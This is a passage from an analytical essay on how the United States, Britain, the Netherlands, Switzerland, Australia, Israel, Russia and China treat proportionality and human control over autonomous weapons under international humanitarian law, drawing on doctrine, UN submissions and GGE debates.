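In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States restated the draft articles and the manual's argument that the law binds the user, not the weapon. But it also described autonomous weapons as "fundamentally different from other weapons", because people can rely on them to select and engage targets.

According to the United States, that difference means people can consider targeting questions while they are still developing the weapon. If engineers can program how it will behave in a potential combat situation, it may be appropriate for them to consider what that programming means under the law of war and to include measures that make civilian casualties less likely. This is about as close as the United States comes to endorsing programmed proportionality. A rule that made a munition hold fire near people would be one such measure,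 but the commander would still weigh lives against military advantage.

In the submission, the United States also explains that it avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" because an operator can have control while exercising little judgement, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve every recommended strike. It adds that automation can improve judgement by freeing the operator from basic tasks, and cites a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

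The button example is a good objection to treating any human input as control, and the State of Palestine makes much the same point with its term "nominal human input". The aircraft system is less helpful for proportionality. Nearly every pilot wants to avoid the ground, so the system's designers could safely assume that intention and write software to carry it out. Weapon designers have no similar basis for assuming how many deaths a commander would accept in an attack on a particular radar.

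By March 2025 the United States was making a more explicitly moral argument. According to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, the US delegation told the GGE that if a computer could make a battlefield decision that saved lives, using it would be more ethical and more consistent with the law than letting civilians die. The delegation also warned against favouring "the dumb weapons of the past". Varella, who writes for Reaching Critical Will, replied that governments had made similar promises about the precision of drones, which then killed thousands of civilians. The American argument applies only if the computer does save lives. The drone record is a reason to doubt claims of precision, but it does not show that autonomous weapons would do worse than the alternatives.

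Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that the dispute over wording continued in March 2026, when the United States refused to accept "human control" in the GGE's draft and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. The change could matter for proportionality because a commander might act carefully and in good faith on very little information, whereas control suggests an ability to limit what the weapon does.

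The United States seems willing to accept control over a weapon's effects, by whatever means, while resisting a separate standard of control by a person. The draft articles of 2023 require a weapon's effects to be controllable, and the 2024 submission quotes with approval a GGE conclusion that control is needed to uphold compliance with proportionality. The submission adds that software can provide this control.

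Not all sponsors of the draft articles share this objection. In August 2026 the United Kingdom told the GGE that it favoured "control and human judgment", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The United States has been more consistent about a treaty. In 2024 it wrote that the time was not right to negotiate one, and that states should first clarify how existing law applies and then look for gaps. In its 2025 submission on military AI, it repeated that the law of war already provides the applicable framework for weapons that use AI. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 16 November, as the CCW's Review Conference opened, that the United States was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty.

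Clarifying the law first is reasonable, and the draft articles are a real attempt to do so. But CCW states decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep the first stage from ending. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the Review Conference closed on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

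## British doctrine since 2011

In 2011 the British military claimed that an attack could be lawful if the weapon's own software assessed proportionality properly, a claim that does not appear in the American documents. In later texts, Britain dropped the claim and promised human control, but it counts limits set before launch as a form of control.

### The claim in paragraph 507

In Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor authorises an attack, believing on the available information that it is lawful, the attack is legally no different from one by a crewed aircraft. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors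 or shared data, without human authorisation.

Paragraph 507 states that an attack "would be entirely legal" provided it satisfied the rules of engagement and "it could be shown that the controlling system appropriately assessed the LOAC principles". The paragraph lists these principles of the law of armed conflict (LOAC) as military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality.

This is machine assessment, in which the software has to assess whether an attack is proportionate and someone has to be able to show that it does so properly, but no person has to judge the particular strike. Elsewhere the ministry wrote that "any system" must verify targets, take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate losses before attacking. That wording implies that the law imposes duties on software, but Article 57 and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* place those duties on people.

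The claim is easier to defend if the duty stays with a person. A commander with good evidence that the software blocks disproportionate strikes might satisfy the American test, which considers risk when the weapon is activated, but not the ICRC's demand that a person determine whether an attack is lawful.

### How hard the ministry thought it would be

The ministry was much less confident in the next paragraph of the note. It expected a considerable technological challenge, with extremely expensive and slow software testing. It thought distinction and proportionality would be especially difficult to apply because they probably contain "elements of ambiguity requiring sophisticated judgement". A machine would probably need artificial intelligence to handle them, by which the ministry meant more than clever automation. It reported a rough consensus that such artificial intelligence was 5 to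 15 years away, arriving between 2016 and 2026.

General progress in AI would not by itself meet the ministry's condition, because someone would still have to show that a particular weapon assessed proportionality properly. Suppose the requirement were 95 per cent confidence that the software wrongly approves fewer than 1 in 1,000 disproportionate strikes. Testers would need about 3,000 independent trials on such strikes without an error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They would also need an agreed right answer for every trial, and close cases do not have one.

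The note also describes an easier route, which is to use autonomous systems where targets are easy to distinguish and the surroundings are uncluttered. The ministry thought that some autonomous operation was probably already achievable in those conditions, using data from missiles such as Brimstone, which attacks armoured vehicles, and ALARM, which homes in on radars. This approach relies more on limiting where a weapon is used than on the machine's own assessment. The ministry doubted that this approach would help much in crowded cities and coastal waters, where it expected future drones to operate.

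The Ministry of Defence gave C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as an example of an automatic weapon already in service. It argued that the damage C-RAM prevents by firing automatically justifies any collateral damage its users expect. People had therefore judged in advance that a whole way of using the weapon was proportionate.

The ministry wrote that it had no current intention of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of command and control over weapons, even though it had declared such aircraft potentially lawful. The note also had limited authority, since according to its preface it "does not describe a position of consensus" and aims to stimulate debate. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, Shields explained that such notes do not go through the same rigorous staffing as formally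 endorsed doctrine.

### What the 2017 doctrine kept and dropped

In 2017 the ministry replaced the note with full doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2). It repeats the example of the searching aircraft almost word for word, including the conclusion that an attack authorised by a person would be lawful. But the passage omits the note's reference to a small technical step and its claim that an attack no person had authorised could be "entirely legal".

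The ministry also dropped its statement that the system must verify targets and avoid disproportionate losses. The 2017 text requires the same precautions but does not specify who must take them. It adds that the process is the same as for a crewed aircraft, which implies that a person must take them.

The ministry replaced the legal claim with a policy that British weapons would always operate under human control, as an "absolute guarantee" of human oversight, authority and accountability. The guarantee allowed people to exercise control by setting a weapon's operating limits, without approving every strike. The ministry acknowledged that a few defensive systems could operate automatically, but said a person always set their parameters.

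The ministry added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. This statement covered very little, because the ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It said that fully autonomous weapons in this sense did not exist and were unlikely in the near future. A loitering munition that compares radar signals with a stored profile has no such understanding, so Britain would have called it automated, although most of the states in Geneva would call it autonomous.

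The ministry kept one safeguard from 2011: whoever held legal responsibility would have to supervise throughout long missions in complex surroundings, because it expected a system to become less predictable as its mission and surroundings became more complex. This supervision implied a two-way data link, though not necessarily a continuous one.

### From control to "involvement"

Britain's definition began to change in 2018. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 welcomed some flexibility in a new ministry paper on human-machine teaming, and thought that pressure from civil society and Parliament had probably brought it about. In the same year Britain submitted a paper to the GGE that described human control as exercised across a weapon's whole life, from development to targeting.

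In a 2023 statement to the GGE, the UK Government said it builds in accountability from the first concept through development, legal assessment and acceptance into service to the decision to deploy. It said the level of human involvement varies with the system and its context, but people must be able to exercise judgement over the outcomes.

Spreading human control across the stages of a weapon's life makes sense for reliability, since a commander in the field cannot test a target-recognition program. It does less for proportionality, because an engineer cannot know how much military advantage destroying a particular radar will bring years later.

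Britain now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI. The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons, but required such involvement in those "which identify, select and attack targets". It said this could mean real-time supervision, or control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters". The Geneva drafts later used a similar phrase about judgement and control.

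### What the phrase requires at the moment of a strike

The 2022 policy might not require anyone to do anything at the moment of a strike. The ministry wrote that people can exercise satisfactory and rigorous control without always supervising in real time, and that requiring such supervision could needlessly limit a weapon's performance. It gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a person could react.

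This example strongly supports automatic fire but, like the Phalanx, is an easy case for proportionality. The need for speed does not justify leaving a loitering munition unsupervised for two hours. The policy would allow a commander to do so only if setting the radar type, the strip and the flight time counted as appropriate involvement in that context. The ministry decides this case by case and gives no general test. Its main discussion of weapons does not repeat the 2017 rule that long, complex missions need supervision throughout.

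"Involvement" is also a broader term than "judgement". An officer who types in a search area is involved, even without considering who lives there. The 2023 statement does require human judgement over outcomes, and the duty to obey IHL still applies, so someone must judge proportionality before launch if nobody will do so later. But neither text specifies how much that person must know about the civilians in the area.

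Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a parliamentary question of 5 September 2022, less than three months after the policy came out, about the government's plans to elaborate on the phrase. The questioner wanted officials and the armed forces to have operational guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable.

### Whether Britain withdrew the legal claim

The ministry withdrew the 2011 note. Its website lists the note as superseded by the 2017 publication, and that publication as superseded by *UK Air Power*. But replacing a document does not retract every statement in it. In 2017 the ministry said it had removed the note's "conceptual elements" and would put them, where appropriate, in a later concept paper. It may have removed the legal claim as one of these elements, because the claim was speculation about future aircraft and did not belong in a guide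 for current operations.

The ministry's 2017 reasons for not wanting autonomous weapons were not legal either. It thought commanders and politicians would be reluctant to give such systems control over lethal force, "no matter how sophisticated they may become", because this could limit their own decision-making.

The 2022 statement comes closer to retracting the 2011 claim. Its legal section says that using a weapon that does not satisfy distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality would breach international law. This is compatible with the 2011 claim, which concerned a weapon that did satisfy them. But an annex on autonomous weapons treats systems that lack meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life as unable to satisfy IHL, which implies that good software alone cannot make an attack lawful.

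Yet the aircraft in paragraph 507 did have some human involvement, because people gave it a mission, an area and a type of target. If setting those parameters can be sufficient involvement, Britain could hold both its 2011 and 2022 positions. It is probably most accurate to say that Britain abandoned the claim as doctrine and added a legal condition to it, without expressly rejecting the idea that software may weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The non-binding draft articles that Britain co-sponsored in 2023 do assign that assessment to a commander.

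A minister can reverse a policy against machine assessment of proportionality when an enemy fields faster weapons, but a belief that such assessment is unlawful would remain an obstacle. Lawyers reviewing a new British weapon must ask whether international law would prohibit its use. Good enough test results might satisfy them if the law allows machine assessment, but no result could if the law requires a person to do the weighing.

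Whether Britain's objection is legal or only a matter of policy also affects what it can say about other countries. If it is only policy, Britain can call another state's weapon unwise or dangerous because it judges proportionality itself, but cannot consistently call it illegal for that reason alone. Britain would also have a stronger reason to support a new treaty rule, since existing law would not already contain the ban.

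### The House of Lords committee

In December 2023 the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published *Proceed with Caution*, which concluded that the government had not lived up to its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". The report criticised the government for having no operational definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one, because without one it was hard to develop policy or take a full part in international talks.

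The government declined to adopt a definition. It wrote in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* that the ministry was consulting technologists, ethicists, legal advisers and civil society groups to develop suitable policies and controls, and assessing how its existing legal, safety and regulatory systems might need to change. The government did not regard the challenge as new, since the armed forces had long experience of adapting to new technology.

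The committee had the stronger argument, because without a definition Parliament cannot easily tell which weapons the promise of human involvement covers. Caution about definitions is reasonable, since the one in the 2017 doctrine was so demanding that it excluded every existing weapon, and one tied to present technology could soon be out of date. However, the usual Geneva description is based on what a weapon does after activation and does not depend on any particular technology.

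Even if Britain adopted it, the definition the committee recommended would still leave open what an officer must know to judge proportionality before launching a munition over a village.

### Rules and projects since 2024

In November 2024 the ministry issued version 1.1 of *JSP 936 Part 1*, its internal rules for dependable AI. According to the document's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the rules require the ministry's AI to comply with national and international law and to follow five ethical principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the document's standard as "appropriate human oversight".

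These rules cover all military AI, including systems that are not used in weapons. They could help a commander judge when to trust a program's output, which matters for any casualty estimate. But "oversight" is another term that can be interpreted in different ways, and "appropriate" raises the same difficulty as it does in the American directive.

By May 2026, a briefing from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology described British policy as "meaningful human control", including human responsibility and accountability. It said Britain does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons that act without human interference. The briefing mainly covered the digital targeting web, a £1 billion project to connect the armed forces' sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The first elements were due in 2026.

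The web is meant to support human decisions, so the relevant question is how well people can judge proportionality with its help. In one of the briefing's hypothetical examples, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby. The example does not mention civilians. Software could consider expected civilian harm when choosing the "best" weapon, much as existing estimating tools do, but a commander would still have to judge proportionality.

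Speed could make this harder. The ministry wants the web to accelerate decisions. According to a 2025 Alan Turing Institute report cited in the briefing, military AI could also increase the number of objects that armies find and strike. A commander who received 60 proposed strikes in an hour would have an average of one minute to judge each.

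## The Netherlands, Switzerland and Australia: judgement before launch

Britain treats limits set before launch as a form of human control, but has published little about how those limits can reflect a judgement about civilian harm. The Netherlands, Switzerland and Australia have tried to explain how decisions people make before launch can govern a strike that nobody approves at the time, with the Netherlands giving the most detailed explanation.

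### The Dutch "wider loop"

The idea of judgement before launch comes from *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a joint report by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on foreign affairs and the CAVV on public international law. The report deals with a hard case because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch.

The advisers distinguished two decision-making "loops". In the narrow loop, the weapon selects and strikes a particular target on its own. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people choose the objective, the kind of target, the weapon, and the time and place. Nobody decides to attack a specific radar, but the advisers regarded that decision as implicit in the decisions to deploy and activate the weapon.

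They divided the targeting process into six phases and matched each with the legal rules that matter most in it. For the munition that hunts a radar in a twenty-kilometre strip, the phases might look like this:

| Phase | Decision in the radar example | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Open a route for friendly aircraft | Lawful aims for the operation |
| 2. Target development | Choose this type of radar; put a clinic on the no-strike list | Distinction |
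| 3. Capabilities analysis | Compare the munition with other weapons | Distinction and precautions |
| 4. Commander's decision | Estimate civilian harm; assign the munition | Proportionality and precautions |
| 5. Planning and execution | Fix the strip and flight time; activate | Proportionality and precautions |
| 6. Assessment | Find out what the munition hit | Civilian harm and accountability |

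People therefore judge proportionality mainly in phases 4 and 5, when they know the place and purpose of the attack. The advisers thought it highly unlikely that a weapon could make this judgement itself within ten years, at least in most situations. They reasoned that military advantage is partly subjective and that the assessment depends on a context that can change rapidly. But they considered the question hypothetical, since the same legal requirements would apply whatever the weapon could do.

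The Dutch government accepted the idea of the wider loop. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, told parliament in *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* that the armed forces would use an autonomous weapon only after people had considered the choice of target and weapon and assessed the possible collateral damage. People would also review the effects afterwards. The ministers saw no need for new rules and rejected in advance any "fully autonomous" weapon, meaning one without meaningful human control even in the wider loop.

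Both documents are imprecise about proportionality. The ministers put the word in brackets after "possible collateral damage", as if estimating the damage were the whole test. Phase 5 of the advisers' six-phase chart describes proportionality as the need to limit side effects as much as possible, which is the duty of precaution. A commander could keep expected deaths as low as possible and still break the proportionality rule if the target had very little military value. The main text of the 2015 report is more accurate, because it requires both an estimate of casualties and a judgement about whether the military advantage justifies them.

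### When circumstances change after activation

Activation is the last chance to consider proportionality if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. AIV and CAVV concluded that the interval between activation and the strike calls for greater restraint in using such a weapon. They added that a commander could not escape accountability by arguing that this interval made the consequences unforeseeable.

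Although the Dutch advisers were permissive about when a person makes the judgement, they set a demanding standard for what that person must know. Armed forces may use these weapons only where it is "almost certain" that they will not violate IHL, and cannot justify using one if nobody can quantify the effect on civilians in advance. A commander who had no idea how many families remained in the strip could not launch. The American *Law of War Manual*'s section on autonomous weapons does not specify how much information is enough.

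Their standard is less helpful once the weapon is in the air. The advisers accepted that an attacker must suspend or cancel an attack that is likely to cause excessive harm, but nobody can cancel an attack by the kind of weapon they defined. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for a ban, wanted commanders to be fully aware of the target area and able to abort an attack quickly. The advisers replied that people have fought without perfect, real-time information since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons have made it possible to abort an attack in flight.

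That is a good answer to a demand for perfect information. But someone firing a catapult chooses where to aim, while the user of a loitering munition may not know which village the radar is in. Suppose the commander learns by radio, forty minutes after launch, that families are returning to the strip. It would be unreasonable to blame the commander for failing to recall a munition that cannot be recalled, but it may be quite reasonable to blame the commander for choosing it if a munition with a working radio link was available. The main protection against changing circumstances therefore has to come from the choice of weapon and tight limits on its flight.

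### The Dutch position since 2022

In their second report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the advisers, AIV and CAVV, called for an explicit international ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2015 they had thought a moratorium neither useful nor feasible. They also stopped describing weapons by whether a person was in, on or beyond the loop, because these terms had not helped the international talks.

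The advisers replaced the loops with a scale of five levels of autonomy. At the fifth level, the weapon selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, "without further human involvement". The advisers considered these weapons incompatible with IHL because nobody controls them. But the definition of the fifth level broadly fits the weapons they had accepted in 2015 on the ground that people controlled them through the wider loop.

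The report is inconsistent on this point. It lists the Israeli Harpy, a munition that searches for radars by itself, as a semi-autonomous weapon, a class it treats as potentially lawful. But the 2015 report described the Harpy as one of the few weapons that leave people out of the narrow loop. If the Harpy's users have no further involvement after launch, the weapon belongs at the fifth level, which would make it unlawful.

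The best way to reconcile these passages is probably to ask who sets the rules for an attack. In several places the advisers describe a fully autonomous weapon as one that learns or changes its own rules and selects targets without human involvement. They define semi-autonomous weapons partly as those that cannot change the criteria people have programmed. On that reading, the ban would not cover a munition that keeps to the radar type, strip and flight time a commander has chosen. The fifth level of the scale would still need rewording.

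The scale was partly the work of two critics of the earlier Dutch position. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) had called the "wider loop" approach overly permissive because it places human control at the planning stage. They also objected to any single formula for human control meant to fit every weapon and every use. The advisers moved towards the critics on both points in their 2022 report, which makes the acceptable degree of autonomy depend on the type of target, the duration, the area, the presence of civilians and the user's ability to understand and monitor the weapon.

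Still, the advisers wrote that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the decision-making process humans should exercise control. The Dutch government already informs parliament by letter before certain military deployments, and the advisers wanted these letters to cover autonomous weapons more fully. Politicians might, for example, confine a weapon to the sea or to defensive tasks. Such limits can exclude whole categories of risk, but politicians could not judge the harm from a particular strike.

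The Dutch government accepted the call for a ban in full and considered its advisers' criteria a good basis for regulation (Hoekstra and Ollongren, *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*). The ministers insisted on precise wording so that the ban would not cover existing defences such as the Goalkeeper gun and Patriot missiles. They declined to define "meaningful human control", because stopping a missile over the open sea calls for different restrictions from fighting in a crowded city. Like the American standard of "appropriate" judgement, this sets no minimum level of human involvement for commanders.

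The Dutch government also described how much its position had changed. The Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted to clarify existing law without committing to a ban or new obligations. In 2025 and 2026, its most visible role in the debate was chairing the GGE, where a Dutch diplomat had to look for wording that other states could accept.

### Switzerland: dividing the legal work

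Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based" approach in an informal paper of March 2016 and developed it in a working paper for the GGE in November 2017. It described autonomous weapons as those able to partly or fully replace a person in tasks governed by IHL, notably in targeting. This definition focuses on individual legal tasks, and for each one a state has to know whether the weapon can perform it reliably and, if not, how a person will.

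A weapon that took over the proportionality judgement from humans would have to make the whole assessment, from estimating the civilian harm to deciding whether it was excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It would also have to repeat the assessment if the scene changed before impact.

Given the technology of the time, Switzerland found it hard to conceive of a weapon that could reliably meet all its user's legal obligations without human control. It regarded whether harm is excessive as a matter of evaluation and value judgement. The operator remains responsible for whatever the machine cannot do, and must either make the assessment personally or use the weapon only in conditions where the machine's shortcomings do not matter.

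This division allows for mixed arrangements. If software could reliably count people near a radar but could not judge the radar's military value, the operator could set a casualty threshold in advance and have the munition estimate only the expected harm. Alternatively, the operator could choose a stretch of empty sea, where there would be almost no one to count.

The Swiss approach is more open to machine assessment than the ICRC's. Better machines could eventually overcome an objection about reliability, whereas the ICRC holds that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful. But the reliability test is hard to pass, because recognising radars or counting people is only part of the comparison that proportionality requires.

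### Australia's system of control

In a working paper for the GGE in March 2019, Australia described the "system of control" that its armed forces already apply to weapons, and argued that it could also govern autonomous weapons. The system has several layers, beginning with law and policy and continuing through design, testing, legal review and training. Later layers cover the choice of a weapon for an operation, the parameters for its use, and the rules and orders that govern force. The last layer is a review after the action.

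Nobody can judge in the early stages whether a particular attack is proportionate. The same is true of the early stages in Britain's approach, which applies control across a weapon's whole life. Designers can make a munition that recognises radars well and switches itself off on time. Testers can measure how often it mistakes a lorry for a radar, and lawyers can reject it if no commander could use it lawfully.

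The judgement has to come in the operational stages, when someone chooses the weapon, sets its parameters and authorises its use. These stages roughly match phases 4 and 5 of the Dutch process. The earlier stages supply some of the facts. A commander needs the test results to estimate how many mistaken strikes to expect, and needs training to understand those results.

Estonia made a similar argument to the GGE in 2019. According to Kayser and Beck (2019), in *Convergence*, it maintained that human interventions must together amount to the necessary control, and that no single one has to do so alone. This works only if the information reaches the person who decides. If the testers know the error rate, an intelligence officer knows where the villagers sleep and the air staff know the radar's military value, but nobody brings these facts together, then nobody has assessed proportionality.

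Australia has stayed close to the positions of its American and British allies. It co-sponsored the 2023 draft articles, which assign the proportionality assessment to a commander. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, notes that Australia was not among 42 states that made a joint statement to the GGE in September 2025. The article describes the statement as advocating "meaningful human control".

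Australia's defence department issued a policy on AI in March 2026 with three requirements: lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and "proportionate controls". "Proportionate" here appears to mean that safeguards should match the risk, not to refer to the law-of-war rule of proportionality. The article in The Cove argues that the policy does not yet give commanders an operational standard. In its example, an officer has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software and has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

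Although this is an opinion article and its example involves a person who approves each strike, it supports the idea behind the system of control. An officer with ninety seconds to decide cannot investigate a neighbourhood, so the officer's judgement will depend heavily on what others have already established. The article proposes that a legal officer check whether the proportionality assessment is sound given the estimate of civilian harm, and that a second person approve riskier strikes. Units would have to write and rehearse such procedures beforehand.

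### How long and how far an advance judgement lasts

None of the three states sets a maximum time or area for an advance judgement. Under the Swiss approach, the operator's assessment remains valid as long as it covers whatever the machine cannot evaluate. Australia's system relies on parameters for each use. In 2022 the Dutch advisers, who are the most specific, accepted "far-reaching autonomy" only for a limited time, within a limited area and against clearly defined targets. They also wanted weapons designed to deactivate themselves if they operate for longer, or over a larger area, than planned.

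Time and area need to be considered together. Suppose groups of civilians enter a region independently, at an average rate of *r* groups per square kilometre per hour. If a munition searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, the chance that at least one group enters the area during the search is 1 − e^(−*rAT*). If *r* is 0.01, the chance is about 5 per cent for a half-hour search of 10 square kilometres. Doubling both raises it to about 18 per cent.

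A commander who wanted to keep the chance at 5 per cent could search 10 square kilometres for about 31 minutes, or 2.5 square kilometres for about two hours. A rule would therefore have to limit the area searched as well as the flight time. The permissible combination also depends on *r*, which might be a hundred times higher near a market than in an olive grove. An entry does not necessarily lead to a casualty, and the commander would still have to weigh the possible harm against the value of the radar.

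This calculation helps with the main objection to advance judgement, that people at the earlier stages cannot foresee who will be near the target. Kayser and Beck record that Belgium told the GGE in 2019 that a longer operation and a wider range of movement create uncertainty, between activation and attack, about when, where and why the weapon will strike. Some delegations went further, and the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) includes their view that human judgement must be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid.

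Supporters of advance judgement can reply that the operating limits exist because people cannot foresee who will be there. A commander does not have to predict every family's movements if the munition can search only a small, empty area for a few minutes. According to AIV and CAVV, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, in 2015 found a version of this argument potentially useful, under which the person who programs a weapon for a defined area and a limited time would count as having already assessed proportionality.

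The reply is convincing if the person who sets the limits knows the place and sets them shortly before launch. It fails if a manufacturer or a distant headquarters sets the same limits for every mission, because they would have no good estimate of *r*. The reply is also more convincing where armed forces can keep civilians out. The Dutch advisers' 2015 report gives the example of a South Korean sentry gun with a fully automatic mode in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which is closed to civilians. A judgement that no civilians are present could stay valid there much longer than in an open valley. In a busy town, the limits might have to be so tight that the commander would need to know where the radar was before launching the munition, and could then aim at it directly.

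## Israel, Russia, China and India on existing law and preset limits

In 2024 Israel, Russia, China and India each sent the UN Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons. None described how to weigh civilian harm in as much detail as the Dutch advisers had. Israel and Russia consider existing law sufficient, India wants to build on what states have already agreed, and China is unsure whether the law is adequate.

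### Israel: the law governs how armies use a weapon

Israel wrote that existing IHL is a sufficient framework for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict. Its reply does not name proportionality, but two of its arguments are directly relevant to the rule.

Israel argues that a weapon's legality cannot be assessed from its capabilities alone, and that the assessment should include the operational context and the type and level of human input. It also warns against confusing how to apply rules that depend on context with whether a weapon is unlawful in itself. Proportionality is a rule that depends on context, so proof that a munition's software cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage would not make the munition illegal in all circumstances.

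This argument easily allows for operating limits, although Israel does not list any in its reply or name a setting where few civilians would be at risk. The argument also makes it harder to defend a weapon on good test results alone, because someone still has to know the context. Israel does not specify who that is or how much they must know. It also does not discuss preset casualty thresholds in the reply, though Israeli forces reportedly used them in Gaza.

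Israel also argues that the primary rules of IHL, such as the rules on targeting, are distinct from concepts such as control, foreseeability, predictability and reliability. It maintains that international law does not require "human control", and that such control is "not an end in and of itself" but may help armies carry out their legal duties.

Israel is right that the proportionality rule does not mention human control. Foreseeability is harder to separate from the rule, which depends on the harm an attacker should expect. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little basis for estimating that harm. Israel could answer that such a commander would break the proportionality rule, so states do not need another rule about foreseeability. That answer is coherent, but Israel would be conceding much of the ICRC's practical point, because an army could then rarely use an unpredictable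 weapon near civilians. They would still disagree about whether to ban such weapons in advance.

### Russia: the mission planner decides

Russia has been more explicit about who bears the duty. The Russian Federation's *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) calls disproportionate use unacceptable and leaves the decision on whether and how to use the weapon to the person who plans the operation and develops the scenarios for the weapon's mission. In a June 2026 paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) added that the law's requirements "apply to humans rather than to machines", a premise the United States shares. The planner therefore seems to be responsible for judging proportionality before launch.

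The planner or commander needs some knowledge to make that judgement. According to the Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), the official who assigns the weapon its task and orders its use is responsible for it, and should have adequate knowledge and skills in operating it. The paper does not mention knowledge of who lives in the target area.

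In 2019 and again in 2024, Russia described proportionality as a relation between "military necessity" and the damage caused. Unlike the treaty rule, this wording suggests judging a strike by its result, and an officer could argue that almost any damage was acceptable if the strike was necessary. But Russia holds that existing law applies in full, so it presumably does not mean to replace the treaty's test.

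Russia accepts that people must keep control over these weapons, but not that they must do so directly. In its 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, it listed eight ways to exercise control:

- making the weapon more reliable and tolerant of faults
- limiting the types of target
- limiting the time, area and scale of its use
- intervening promptly and deactivating it
- testing it in realistic conditions
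- letting only trained people operate it
- monitoring its manufacture
- monitoring its dismantling and disposal

The second and third are operating limits. Russia argued in 2021 that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make a weapon more predictable and so help it comply with IHL. Testing gives the planner an error rate, but a factory inspection provides no information about families living beside a radar. Russia does not require any particular combination of these measures, so a state could test the weapon, train its operators, inspect the factory and claim to be in control without anyone having estimated the civilian harm. Only the planner's separate duty to obey the law would require that estimate.

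Russia wants either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to be able to change the weapon's mode or switch it off. It does not specify whether a person has to run that system, so its position may allow one machine to supervise another.

Russia's definition of lethal autonomous weapons is also narrow. It covers only fully autonomous uncrewed systems and excludes ordnance, so it seems to leave out the loitering munition that searches a strip of land for a radar. In 2019 Russia also opposed discussing drones under this heading. Russia applies the proportionality rule to all weapons, including those outside its definition, but the exclusions would keep some of the hardest cases out of the Geneva talks.

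### Russia's claim that automation improves compliance

Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce accidental strikes on civilians. In its 2019 paper, it attributes some of the harm in war to operators' errors, their mental and physical state, and their "ethical, religious or moral stance". In its 2026 paper, it adds that AI helps in observing proportionality and other rules by improving understanding of the civilian environment.

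Software does not panic or tire, and better information about civilians would help a commander estimate the expected harm, but not the value of the target. Russia's reference to an operator's ethics is more troubling. Although removing a prejudiced soldier from the decision might well protect civilians, a soldier who refuses to fire because too many people would die may be applying the proportionality rule correctly. Austria and Egypt want to preserve that kind of judgement.

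A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer errors. Suppose human operators wrongly strike 4 per cent of the civilian vehicles they examine, and an autonomous weapon wrongly strikes 1 per cent. Operators who examine 100 civilian vehicles would make 4 mistaken strikes on average. If the weapon examines 500 because it is cheap and fast, it would make 5. Russia's argument is sound for a fixed number of encounters, but supporting it beyond that requires evidence of how armies would use the weapons as well as how accurate they are.

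In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Mako uses the war in Ukraine to dispute Russia's claim. He reports that civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120 per cent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. One of his examples is a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable, which enemy jamming cannot disrupt. Its operator can see the target and abort the strike throughout the flight, yet Mako writes that Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians.

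This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because people chose those targets. Deliberately attacking civilians also violates the principle of distinction, so the question of proportionality does not arise. Mako's example does show that even continuous, direct human control does not ensure that an army obeys the law.

### China: acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China's position has shifted. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons "to fill the legal gap", according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Its April 2018 position paper did not repeat that support, although its delegation called for a ban a few days later.

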